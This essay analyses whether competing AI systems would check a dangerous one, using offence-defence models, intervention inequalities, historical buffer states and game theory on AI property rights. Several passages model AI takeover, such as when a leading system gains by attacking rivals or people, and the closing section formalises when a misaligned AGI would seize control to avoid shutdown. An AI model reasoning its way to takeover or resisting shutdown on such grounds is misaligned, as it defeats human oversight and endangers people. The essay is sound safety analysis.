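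Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months, since January 2026. At that rate, the 5-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra was equivalent to about two and a half months. Small gaps may also be measurement error. Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which leaves a 28% chance that it is not.

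An overall score can also hide a lead in one skill. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but scored below Fable 5.1 on programming. If breaking into rivals' computers is the quickest route to a decisive advantage, skill at that matters more than the overall score. Open-weight models lag further in cybersecurity, where Mantell and Stewart put them six to seven months behind.

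On general ability, the best open-weight model is about three months behind closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By this measure, the lag grows by one day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so it depends partly on release dates.

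Computing power is much less evenly spread than ability. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A company with an equally good model and a seventh of the chips could run only about a seventh as many instances of it. That would be a large disadvantage if each side were searching for flaws in the other's software.

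None of these comparisons includes everything the companies have built. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace of progress had barely changed apart from one jump, but that it has clearly risen when internal models are included. Two companies could therefore tie in public while one was months ahead in private. A company that saw its system pulling ahead would also have a commercial reason not to reveal how it had achieved this.

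LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a big lead, but companies now work hard to keep theirs secret. Theft could spread them anyway. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that if a company trains an AI that outperforms the best human researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. Such a theft would narrow the gap between countries, but a stolen copy of a misaligned system would also be misaligned.

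### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the AI industry to slow down. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that his first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. The most detailed evidence about this came in November from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. A small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Growth in training compute did not explain the change, and the team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

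Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that research labour has to speed up about tenfold to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. A model's capabilities depend on how much computing power is used to train it and how efficiently the training uses that power. If computing power grows no faster than before, efficiency has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding more efficient methods takes experiments as well as labour, and experiments need chips. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be roughly the square of the speed-up in efficiency, or four to nine times. Faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about twelve.

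Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under the most aggressive version of their forecasting model, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as the point where a company would rather use only AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Most of their extrapolations give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028.

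There are good reasons to be careful with the METR figure. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's team found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Mowshowitz notes that the team saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore have to take a good deal on trust, whichever conclusion they draw. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator, using figures in the private version of the report.

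Most of the acceleration is also in tasks with clear right answers, which many research tasks lack. Epoch AI tested whether AI could do its employees' work. Mantell and Stewart report that six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and could not yet replace the staff. In November, Hong found that neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Computing capacity could be another constraint. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions to the world's supply have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023, so the supply of chips for experiments is not accelerating along with the models.

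The first premise depends mainly on whether the acceleration keeps building on itself. If T keeps falling because better AI does better research, p is above 1 and a small lead can become decisive. If T falls once and then stays constant, growth is exponential again. A one-time change has a precedent. Epoch AI compared several curves against past progress, and on three of four measures the best fit was a pair of straight trends, with "reasoning" models (which work through a problem before answering) making a single jump and then improving two to three times as fast as other models. But the speed-up that METR measured looks like a separate event, because it began about a year after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. A year of data from one company isn't enough to tell a second jump from the start of runaway acceleration.

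Even a one-time speed-up would make a lead more valuable. If every company's doubling time fell from four months to two, a company three months ahead would be 2.8 times as capable as its rivals instead of 1.7 times. The effect would be much larger if only one company's doubling time fell. If it started level with its rivals, after a year it would be 64 times as capable as at the start, while they would be eight times as capable. The near tie between Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that no company has pulled ahead this way so far, at least among public models.

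### When a close race does not help

Philosophers call the question of whether power will end up with one AI system or several the polarity problem. One model of it needs only three lengths of time: how long the leader takes to prepare an attack, how long the follower takes to prepare a defence, and how far the follower lags behind. The attack succeeds if:

attack time < defence time + lag

Suppose a follower is 90 days behind the leader and needs 10 days to prepare its defence. Any attack the leader can prepare in under 100 days will succeed. If the follower catches up completely, an attack that takes less than 10 days to prepare will still succeed. A small gap between companies can make the world safer only while attacks take longer to prepare than defences.

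The model's result is a problem for LeCun's view that gradual progress will keep people safe. The result is the same whether systems take one year or ten to become dangerous, provided that the leader and follower take equally long and the lag between them stays the same. But the model assumes that the follower starts building its defence only once it has become powerful itself. People could start earlier and have a defence ready when the leader becomes dangerous, before the follower catches up.

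A leader that could attack its rivals might still decide not to. Attacking is worthwhile if the chance of success is greater than (N − F) / (V − F), where V is the value of winning, F is the value of failing, and N is the value of leaving its rivals alone. If winning is worth 100, peace 50 and failure nothing, the leader needs better than even odds. If failure is worth 45, almost as much as peace, a 10% chance is enough. The prospect of competition could also make a system attack early. If it expects rivals to overtake it, peace might be worth only 20, and with failure again worth nothing, it would attack if its chance of success were better than one in five.

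Having several rivals helps contain the leading system even if none of them could win alone, because the leader must divide its effort among them and defeat them all to gain a decisive advantage. If it doesn't know how advanced they are, it can't be sure that it is ahead. Secrecy could therefore deter an attack, though it also makes the publicly known gaps between systems unreliable and makes it harder for rivals to know that they need a defence.

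How long an attack and a defence take depends on the offence-defence balance, which varies widely by type of attack. In cyberattacks, the attacker usually has the advantage when both sides put in little effort. Suppose a program has a hundred flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random. There is a 99% chance that they find different flaws, and the attacker gets in. But with enough effort, the defender might find and fix nearly all the flaws, and can send the same fixes to every computer that runs the program. Millidge thinks the balance generally favours defenders who have their own AI security engineers, but suspects that a system far ahead of everyone else would be very good at attacking.

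Defenders who fix a flaw can still be attacked through it until the fix reaches users. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, studied security fixes that had not yet reached users of the Firefox browser. It then built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each and without human help. Epoch's researchers ran the test offline and could not repeat it with Chrome. Still, the model was well short of the frontier, and it could exploit flaws the defenders had already fixed because the fixes were slow to reach users and revealed where the flaws were.

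Engineered pathogens are different because defenders can't send a fix to human bodies over the internet. They have to notice the outbreak, work out what is causing it, and make and distribute treatments while the disease spreads. Better AI could shorten the research but would speed up manufacturing and clinical trials less. During the Covid-19 pandemic, scientists designed a vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but testing it and getting it to the first members of the public took most of a year. An attacker would have to work in secret and might need weeks or months to prepare, according to Millidge. That gives defenders some chance to catch it before it releases a pathogen, but after a release, equally clever rivals could still be far too slow to contain the disease.

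A cyberattack on other developers could eliminate the rival systems and leave one in control. A pathogen might kill the people those rivals were supposed to protect while leaving the rivals' computers running, at least for a while. An attacker wouldn't need a decisive strategic advantage to do that, or even a lead. The defences that would help most, such as the air filters and sensors that Buterin wants in ordinary buildings, have to be in place before anyone knows whether they will be needed. A rival system would need a reason to spend its resources on them.

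## Why the checks depend on rivals that value human life

*Gaming the Future*, a book from the Foresight Institute, is optimistic that a variety of AI systems would reproduce the checks and balances of the US Constitution. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) replies that such systems might check each other and still act towards people like an unchecked government. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of what people can.) For example, four systems could be strong enough to stop the fifth and still let the hospital lose power. They might watch one another constantly and block every attempt to break into their own computers, while none of them counts a patient's death as a loss.

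Containment by rivals needs enough of them to have a motive to protect people. The main argument against taking that motive for granted goes like this:

1. A system spends resources on resisting something only if it threatens what the system values, or what the system needs to get what it values.
2. A system that is indifferent to people gives their lives no weight of their own.
3. So harm to people gives an indifferent system a reason to act only if the same events also threaten the system or its plans.
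4. A dangerous system can sometimes harm people without threatening its rivals.
5. In those cases, indifferent rivals will not protect people.

The claim that systems resist only threats to what they value is close to true by definition if "values" is meant broadly. A system trained never to stand by while people die values human life in this sense, whether or not it feels anything for them. It is more debatable whether a dangerous system could harm people without threatening its rivals. It probably could with an engineered pathogen, but this would be harder with an attack on an electricity grid that its rivals also depended on.

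In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a thousand AI systems are no help if each cares about a slightly different strange goal. At least some, they write, must specifically want flourishing people to continue to exist. AISafety.info's *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* responds to LeCun and reaches a similar conclusion. It grants that his plan holds some promise but argues that a defensive AI has to be "robustly 'good'" before it can defend anyone.

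### When a rival would step in

A simple inequality shows how much concern a rival would need. It intervenes when:

a × H + S > C

Here H is the harm to people, a is the weight the rival gives to that harm, S is the threat to the rival itself, and C is what the rival would lose by intervening. The weight is 0 if the rival ignores harm to people and 1 if it counts that harm as heavily as the same amount of harm to itself.

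Suppose that cutting off a city's homes and hospitals does 100 units of harm to people (H) and threatens a rival with a loss of 5 units (S), and that the rival would lose 8 units by stopping it (C). A rival that is indifferent to people stays out, because 5 is less than 8. If it gives harm to people a weight of just 0.05, it steps in, because the total harm it counts rises to 5 + 0.05 × 100 = 10. The break-even weight is (C − S)/H, or 0.03.

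This is encouraging because developers wouldn't have to build a perfectly selfless system. When the harm is enormous, a rival that cares about people a twentieth as much as it cares about itself may be enough. But the same rival is much less useful when the harm is small. Cutting off a single hospital might do 2 units of harm, which would add only 0.1 to the rival's reasons to step in, so it would stay out. A dangerous system could exploit this by taking one hospital at a time. The rival would add up the harms and step in early, but only if it saw where this was heading.

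Under the inequality, indifferent rivals are a less reliable check, because they intervene only when the threat to themselves exceeds what they would lose by intervening. Suppose the fifth system also breaks into its competitors' data centres, which raises the threat to each of them from 5 to 12. Even an indifferent rival would then fight. If the fifth system retreats from the data centres but keeps the grid, the threat falls back to 5 and the rival stops, although the hospital still has no power. A dangerous system could also reduce the threat in advance by promising to leave a rival alone or paying it to stay out. If the threat fell to zero, even the rival with a weight of 0.05 would stay out, because its concern for people adds only 5, which is less than the 8 it would lose by intervening.

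The inequality ignores the chance that an intervention fails and the presence of other rivals. If the rival has a 70% chance of success and loses 8 whether or not it succeeds, its expected benefit falls from 10 to 7 and it stays out. Four rivals that split the loss evenly would lose only 2 each, so even indifferent ones would join in. But each would prefer the other three to bear the loss, and if they all wait, nobody intervenes.

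### Whether a little concern is the right kind

Yudkowsky and Soares would object to representing an AI's concern for people as a single number. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they argue that acting nicely 95% of the time doesn't make an AI 95% nice. Its good behaviour could have many causes, and few of them would lead it to look after people once it could reshape the world.

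Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI that wants to preserve people to human conservationists. People who want to preserve nature might still get rid of mosquitoes that kill children and parasites that cause agony, if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve people might want to edit them first. It might instead copy their brains into a simulation to save physical matter, or decide that nearly all life forms count equally as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations rather than predictions. The examples show that H in the inequality has to be the harm as the rival measures it. A rival that thought a scanned brain was as good as a living patient would see very little harm in a hospital losing power if someone had already scanned the patients.

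Containment requires less than Yudkowsky and Soares ask for. They are mainly concerned with what a superintelligence would do once it could get exactly what it wanted, and for the outcome to be good, it may well need to care about people in just the right way. To oppose a plague, a rival only has to think that billions of deaths are worth preventing. A system that wanted to keep people as curiosities would have a reason to prevent those deaths, though people might not enjoy living under its protection. So distorted concern might be enough to stop an extermination, even if it is nowhere near enough for a good future.

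### What happened to weak states between strong ones

Strong powers have often been hostile to each other and mostly indifferent to a weaker one. In 1772, Austria and Russia were at odds over Russia's victories against the Ottoman Empire, and Prussia feared a war between them. The three powers settled the matter by taking about 30% of Poland's territory. Poland then tried to strengthen itself, and in 1790 it signed a defensive alliance with Prussia. When Russia invaded two years later, Prussia refused to help, and in 1793 it joined Russia in taking more of Poland's land because it now had more to gain from that than from the alliance. A third partition in 1795 took the rest of Poland's territory.

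At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, thirteen European states and the United States agreed on rules for claiming Africa's coasts and promised to look after the survival and welfare of the local population. No African government attended. King Leopold II of Belgium then ran the Congo as his private possession, with forced labour on such a scale that many historians put the death toll in the millions. The other powers did little for most of two decades. After missionaries, journalists and a British consul publicised the abuses, international pressure helped push Belgium into taking the colony from Leopold in 1908. A little concern did make a difference, but far too late for most of the victims.

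*Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses the division of Africa as a model of what a superintelligence might do to everyone. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* compares AI systems to rival colonisers who exploited the same peoples. One commenter replied that the colonial powers mostly fought each other and that it mattered which of them a people sided with, giving the example that the Cherokee in North America fared much better than the Pequot. But the commenter did not claim that colonised peoples generally ended up better off.

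Siam, now Thailand, is the best historical case for relying on indifferent rivals. It lay between British Burma and French Indochina, and in 1896 Britain and France agreed that neither would send troops into its central river basin without the other's consent. Neither had to care about the Siamese, because each wanted to keep the other at a distance. In terms of the inequality, the threat to each power was larger than the cost of keeping the other out. Siam also reformed its government and gave up large territories to both powers, and it survived as an independent state.

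Siam seems to have been lucky. In *State Death in the International System* (2004), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are significantly more likely to die than others. Each rival fears that its opponent will take the land between them, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen dispute the cause in *When States Die* (2012), arguing that territorial disputes reliably predict state death. *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) tests both explanations on data that include groups holding territory without recognition. It finds strong support for Fazal's explanation and none for the idea that territorial disagreements cause both buffer status and state death.

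Fazal's mechanism is a problem for people who would rely on indifferent AI systems. A system with no use for the hospital's electricity might still seize the grid to stop a competitor from getting it first. A threatened rival has a reason to keep the grid from the fifth system, but not necessarily a reason to give it back.

Fazal finds that violent state death almost ceased after 1945. Her later book, *State Death*, credits a norm against conquest that the United States supported. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), research by Lemke suggests that the norm lowered death rates even more for unrecognised territorial groups than for sovereign states. Strong powers can evidently leave weak ones alone for decades. But somebody powerful has to want the rule and be willing to enforce it, so the norm doesn't show that indifferent rivals would be enough to protect humans.

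The comparison with states understates the danger in one respect. Most Poles lived through the partitions because the conquerors wanted taxpayers and soldiers, but an AI system that could run everything with machines would not need people. The comparison also overstates the danger in another respect, because developers have a large though imperfect influence on what AI systems value, while Poland had no say in what Prussia valued. If developers can make enough of those systems value human life, the history of indifferent powers is a poor guide.

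### How large the aligned share must be

How many systems would have to care depends on the offence-defence balance. Let s be the aligned share, and suppose for now that every system outside it attacks. If each unit of defending power counts as much as d units of attacking power, the defenders win when d × s is greater than 1 − s. Rearranged, this gives:

s > 1/(1 + d)

The defenders need more than a quarter of all AI power if defence is three times as effective as attack, more than half if the two are equally effective, and more than three quarters if attack is three times as effective as defence.

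*Michael Thiessen's Shortform* gives a reason to expect a low d. An AI that guards a house can't just wait for attacks, because another AI could cut the power or destroy its processor with a laser. Thiessen thinks it would have to monitor and control a hugely outsized part of the world. If that meant nine units of defence for each unit of attack, the aligned share would have to be above 90%. The argument seems too pessimistic for software, where fixes are easy to copy, but it is more convincing for pathogens, which an attacker can release in one place while a defender has to guard everywhere.

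The formula also treats every indifferent system as an attacker, although some might do nothing. Suppose again that the fifth system holds 30% of all AI power and each of its four rivals holds 17.5%. If all four defend people, they can win as long as d is above 0.43. If two defend people and the other two stand aside, d has to be above 0.86. If only one defends people and the other three stand aside, d has to be above 1.7, but if those three join the attack, d has to be above 4.7. It therefore matters a great deal whether indifferent systems join the attack or stay out of it.

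The commenter on *A Common-Sense Case* gave a reason to expect the defenders to be better organised. Misaligned systems have different goals, while systems that are even partly aligned share a concern for people's welfare and could form a coalition around it. The commenter cited the Second World War, in which the Allies had democracy in common while the Axis was a coalition of necessity. The example is mixed because the Allies also needed the Soviet Union, which then dominated Eastern Europe for four decades. A coalition that protects people may also need members that are indifferent to their welfare, and those members would remain after the conflict.

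A coalition made up entirely of caring systems could create a different problem, an extreme concentration of power. According to AISafety.info, defensive systems that coordinated well might end up with uncontested power, as what the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks calls an "AI Leviathan". It could permanently stop misaligned systems from causing ruin, but many people who favour competition among AI systems hope to avoid that concentration of power.

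### Loyalty to an owner and concern for people

Developers could make systems obedient without increasing the aligned share. Suppose a steel company owns one of the four rivals, and the system does exactly what the company wants. The system isn't misaligned, because it pursues the goals its users intend, but it gives the hospital's patients only as much weight as the company does. It may step in if the company's managers are decent people, but if they tell it to stay out of other firms' business, it won't act when the hospital loses power.

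Loyal systems could also be dangerous if their owners asked them to join the attack. O'Keefe (2025) proposes "Law-Following AIs", which are loyal to the people or organisations they act for, but only within the law. In high-stakes settings such as government, they would refuse to break the law for anyone. A rival like this wouldn't help the fifth system to cut off the hospital illegally. It might not stop the attack either, since most common-law countries impose no general duty to rescue a stranger. Even so, obedience to the law could make containment much easier. In the electricity example, if three rivals stand aside instead of joining the attack, the remaining defender needs a d of 1.7 rather than 4.7.

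### If developers can align the checkers, why not the dangerous system?

Critics often call containment by rivals circular. If developers know how to make four systems care about people, they can use the same method on the fifth, and nobody will need to contain it. If they don't know how, they have no more reason to trust the four than the fifth. AISafety.info says that nobody yet knows how to align a defensive AI reliably.

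This would be decisive if all developers knew the same things and took the same care, but they don't. One company might have a method that works, while another hasn't heard of it or skips it to save time. Somebody could also corrupt a system that was originally safe. *AI Safety in the Presence of Multiple ASI Systems* (2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) describes a hypothetical unhinged programmer who removes the safeguards from a household robot and then gets its help to do the same to other robots. The essay concludes that people could soon have no protection from misaligned systems except safe ones. In cases like these, safe systems are needed to protect people, but they also have to be strong enough to do it.

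Having several systems might still protect people if every developer uses an alignment method that works only some of the time. *The Polarity Problem* observes that a world with one dominant system is about as safe as that system is likely to be aligned. With several systems, people might survive even if each one's chance of being aligned isn't very high, as long as a "critical mass" of them turn out to be aligned. The paper adds that people might have some influence as junior members of a coalition, as small states do.

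Whether this helps depends on d. Suppose there are five systems of equal strength, that each has the same independent chance of being aligned, and that all the misaligned ones fight on the same side. The aligned share is then large enough with the following probabilities:

| Value of d | Aligned systems needed out of five | Chance of enough, if each has a 30% chance | Chance of enough, if each has a 60% chance |
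|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 47% | 91% |
| 1 | 3 | 16% | 68% |
| 1/3 | 4 | 3% | 34% |

A single dominant system would have a 30% or 60% chance of being aligned. Five systems are safer than one if defence has a large advantage over attack, and much more dangerous if attack has the large advantage. If attack and defence are equally effective, five systems are safer only if developers succeed at alignment more often than they fail. Aligning only some of the systems can be enough, but having more attempts at alignment is not an advantage in itself.

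These figures assume that all the systems are equally strong, which may understate how much the outcome depends on chance. *"Redundant" AI alignment*, which models many AIs that are supposed to rein in any one that gets out of control, instead draws each system's capability at random from the same distribution. If capabilities vary widely, one misaligned system could outweigh several aligned ones, or the reverse.

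The figures also assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, but shared flaws in alignment methods could make attempts fail together. If all five developers used one method that worked either for everyone or for no one, the chance of success would be 30% whatever the value of d. That is worse than the 47% but better than the 16%, so diversity helps only when defence is strong enough for a few good systems to be enough.

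With a very large number of independent systems, the aligned share is close to the chance of aligning each one. Containment then works if that chance is above 1/(1 + d), where a defender's power counts for d times an attacker's. If the chance is one in ten, d must be more than nine. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that people might get a tenth of the universe if developers could make one AI in ten good, but they imagine the good systems striking a deal rather than winning a fight. They think developers are nowhere near one in ten, because nobody can specify what AI systems trained with today's methods end up caring about. The good behaviour of current models is some evidence against this view, but it's weak, since a model can behave well in familiar situations for reasons that wouldn't make it defend people when that required a sacrifice.

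## Whether self-interested rivals would protect people anyway

Several writers accept that many AI systems could be indifferent to people, but think an attack on people would threaten those systems' own interests more than it first appears. Similarly, a shopkeeper who doesn't care about the neighbours may still call the police when someone robs them, because the thief might come to the shop next. If these writers are right, rivals might protect people even if only a small share of AI systems were aligned.

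Most of these writers try to explain why an AI system wouldn't attack people itself. But containment also requires rivals to have a reason to stop another system's attack.

### The law that AI systems need among themselves

The economist Robin Hanson made the legal argument in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He notes that people choosing a foreign country to retire to would look for low prices and protection from theft and violence, not survey results about the inhabitants' values. Hanson thinks people should judge a future full of far more capable robots in the same way. If the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects human property, people could live comfortably on their savings, whatever the robots' values.

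It is hard to explain why robots would apply the same property law to humans as to one another. Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, tries to do so in *The case for AI property rights* (2025). He observes that the property in Alaska is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution to take it, and they would easily win a war over it. He thinks they leave it alone mainly because seizing it would make every other owner wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing.

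In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Assadi applies this to a world where people no longer do any useful work. Suppose there are weak, middling and strong AI systems. If the strong ones take everything humans own, the weak ones learn what happens to owners who are no longer useful. They expect to become obsolete too, so they have a reason to object now. They could demand higher pay, refuse to work, or wreck their own data centres rather than hand them over. This is more useful for containment than Hanson's version because it gives some systems a selfish reason to resist an attack on people.

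The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, suggested that AI systems could protect every owner who still does useful work and rob the rest. Assadi answered that no system that expects to become obsolete should want that rule. His answer assumes that AI progress continues and that old systems can't keep up by upgrading themselves. Filan thought upgrades might be much easier for software than for human brains. He also pointed out that people don't spare pigs out of fear that a stronger species will one day treat humans as humans treat pigs. Assadi replied that hardly anyone has thought about pigs in this way, whereas AI systems will know from the start that stronger ones are coming.

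Assadi's main historical evidence is Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks seized most land and factories. Industrial output fell by about 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. This happened during a civil war, so the seizures can't account for the whole collapse. The bigger problem with the comparison is that the Bolsheviks robbed nearly everybody. AI systems that robbed only humans would draw a much clearer line between victims and everyone else, and legal orders have often protected their members while dispossessing outsiders.

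*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) mentions that Edward I expelled the Jews from England when his debts to them came due, and that the Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of merchants with Jewish ancestry. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portugal because they couldn't recover debts from anyone the Inquisition had imprisoned. Assadi's argument predicts this kind of cost, yet the Inquisition survived for nearly three centuries.

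The Cherokee are an even harder case, because they had treaties with the United States and had taken up settled farming, as Thomas Jefferson's policy encouraged. In the 1830s the government forced them off their land anyway. Assadi considers this a mistake even on selfish grounds, since it made other tribes distrust American offers and worsened later wars. He may be right, but white Americans kept buying and selling land with confidence because they knew the government wouldn't force them off theirs.

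Assadi replies that groups rob each other most completely when they have never shared a legal system, as when British settlers destroyed the society they found in 19th-century Tasmania. An ice-cream seller on a beach is far less sophisticated than Amazon but is still safe from it, because both developed under the same legal system. He therefore expects people to be safer if many varieties of AI system enter the human economy gradually than if a separate and much stronger society of AIs appears suddenly. He put the chance of runaway improvement in AI software at 5–10%, partly because computing power would stay fixed while it happened. That figure now looks low, because METR later estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

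### A game in which trade beats fighting

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, want the law to give advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They argue for this with a game between humanity and a misaligned AI of roughly human ability. Each side can attack or leave the other alone. For people, attacking includes switching the AI off or retraining it. The payoffs are in arbitrary units:

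| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for people, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both attack and end up with 1,000 each instead of 3,000.

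A treaty wouldn't solve the problem, because a side that broke it and won would leave no court to punish it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each such exchange is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep trading until one attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it could have won by attacking at the start.

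Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means giving later gains less weight than earlier ones. They say that including it would generally just require more exchanges, but more exchanges are not always enough, because discounting limits the total value of all future trade. If each exchange counts for 99% as much as the one before, an endless series of them is worth only 300, and attacking is worth far more. For trade to be worth more than 5,000, each exchange must count for more than 99.94% as much as the last. If the two sides trade daily, an AI could discount the future by nearly 20% a year and still prefer peace. But a one-in-a-thousand chance each day that trade would break down for some other reason would make attacking better.

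Even when trade is worth more than victory, peace isn't guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack still does better to attack than to wait. Salib and Goldstein recognise this, and hope that granting AI systems rights would show them that people intend to cooperate. The game also treats all AI systems as a single player, so it can explain why an AI might keep the peace with people, but is little help in predicting whether one AI would protect people from another.

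*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) argues for similar rights using the example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips. At a human level of ability, such a system could make more paperclips by earning money and buying wire than by stealing, because theft might get it shut down. If it could own nothing, it would have less to lose and more reason to deceive people. Barnett expects the incentive to trade to weaken once people have little power, but thinks that people would also be less of an obstacle by then, much as hunter-gatherers are little obstacle to governments today.

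In the discussion that followed, a critic described an AI working under a contract that people manage badly. The AI could double its wealth if those people died in a pandemic, and would have a 40% chance of being caught if it started one. Even if it lost everything when caught, its expected wealth would be 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 times what it had before. The critic argued that human law works despite such temptations because nearly all police officers, judges and ordinary people care about following shared norms. The law would be much harder to maintain if nobody cared about those norms and each enforcer was looking for a chance to cheat.

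The critic's other objection, which matters more for containment, is that AI systems that cared nothing for people could all gain by dispossessing them together and sharing the proceeds. Barnett had cited research showing that rational opponents can usually find a bargain that both prefer to war. The critic answered that the bargain might amount to extortion, with worse terms for people each time, until the last offer was a painless death. Barnett didn't think this would happen. He expects AI systems to create so much wealth that people could retire comfortably even on a poor bargain, though he admitted that he hadn't fully defended this view.

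### What trade would pay

Trade could protect people in a simpler way if AI systems needed human workers. A worker can be worse than their employer at everything and still be worth hiring. In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, and Betty is an accountant who would charge $300 to prepare Alice's tax return. Betty needs an hour and Alice would need only half an hour. But that half hour of Alice's time is worth $500, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty. Betty has a comparative advantage in tax returns because she gives up less to do them.

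An AI could be in Alice's position. Salib and Goldstein imagine one that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible and has too few computer chips. It could control robots to maintain its servers, but that would use chips it needs for mathematics, so it hires people and pays them in vaccine designs or electricity. Hiring people remains worthwhile however clever the AI becomes, as long as chips are scarce and human workers don't use them up. If the AI were short of energy instead, the arrangement would fail, because people need energy to live and the AI could do the same work with less.

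Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people will earn enough to live on. Suppose an AI can do an hour of human work for 50 cents, including the value of whatever else its chips could have done in that time. Nobody will pay a person more than 50 cents for the same work, so someone who works 12 hours a day earns at most $6. If food, heating and shelter take 30 kilowatt-hours of energy a day at 15 cents each, they cost $4.50 and the worker survives. If AI systems then bid the price of energy up to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, those needs cost $9 and the worker starves, despite still having a comparative advantage in something.

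Salib and Goldstein think people could instead become very rich, because an AI's time might be so valuable that it would pay people well to save it an hour. This could happen while chips are scarce. But high chip prices are also a reason to build more chips, and as chips became cheaper, the most anyone would pay a person would fall too.

Assadi's argument doesn't depend on AI systems wanting human labour, because people could live on their investments instead of wages. But then their safety depends on the law again. Trade would give a rival some reason to defend people, but only up to what their business is worth to it. An AI company that earned a million dollars a year from a hospital would have little reason to spend a billion dollars protecting it.

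### What a system would risk by alarming its rivals

A dangerous system might also leave people alone because it doesn't know what its rivals value. Suppose it would gain 5 units by taking the hospital's electricity, but would lose 200 if a rival secretly cared about people and retaliated. If it thinks the chance of this is above 2.5%, the expected loss exceeds the gain. A few caring systems could therefore protect people from many dangerous ones, provided nobody knew which systems cared. Even a rival indifferent to people might see the theft as a warning that the thief would harm anyone in its way.

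This protection would last only as long as the AI systems remained unsure about one another. They may become good at inspecting one another's weights. A patient system could also test its rivals by cutting off one small clinic and watching how they responded. And fear of rivals doesn't deter a system from a crime they can't trace, such as secretly releasing a pathogen.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, offers a way to put numbers on the decision to attack. In his model, a misaligned AGI earns one unit of reward in each period that it keeps running. If it stays under human control, there is a probability p in every period that people shut it down for good. Instead, it can pay a one-off cost, C, to take over, after which nobody can shut it down. Its discount factor, γ, is the weight it gives to the next period's reward compared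 with this one's. It does better by taking over if:

C < γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

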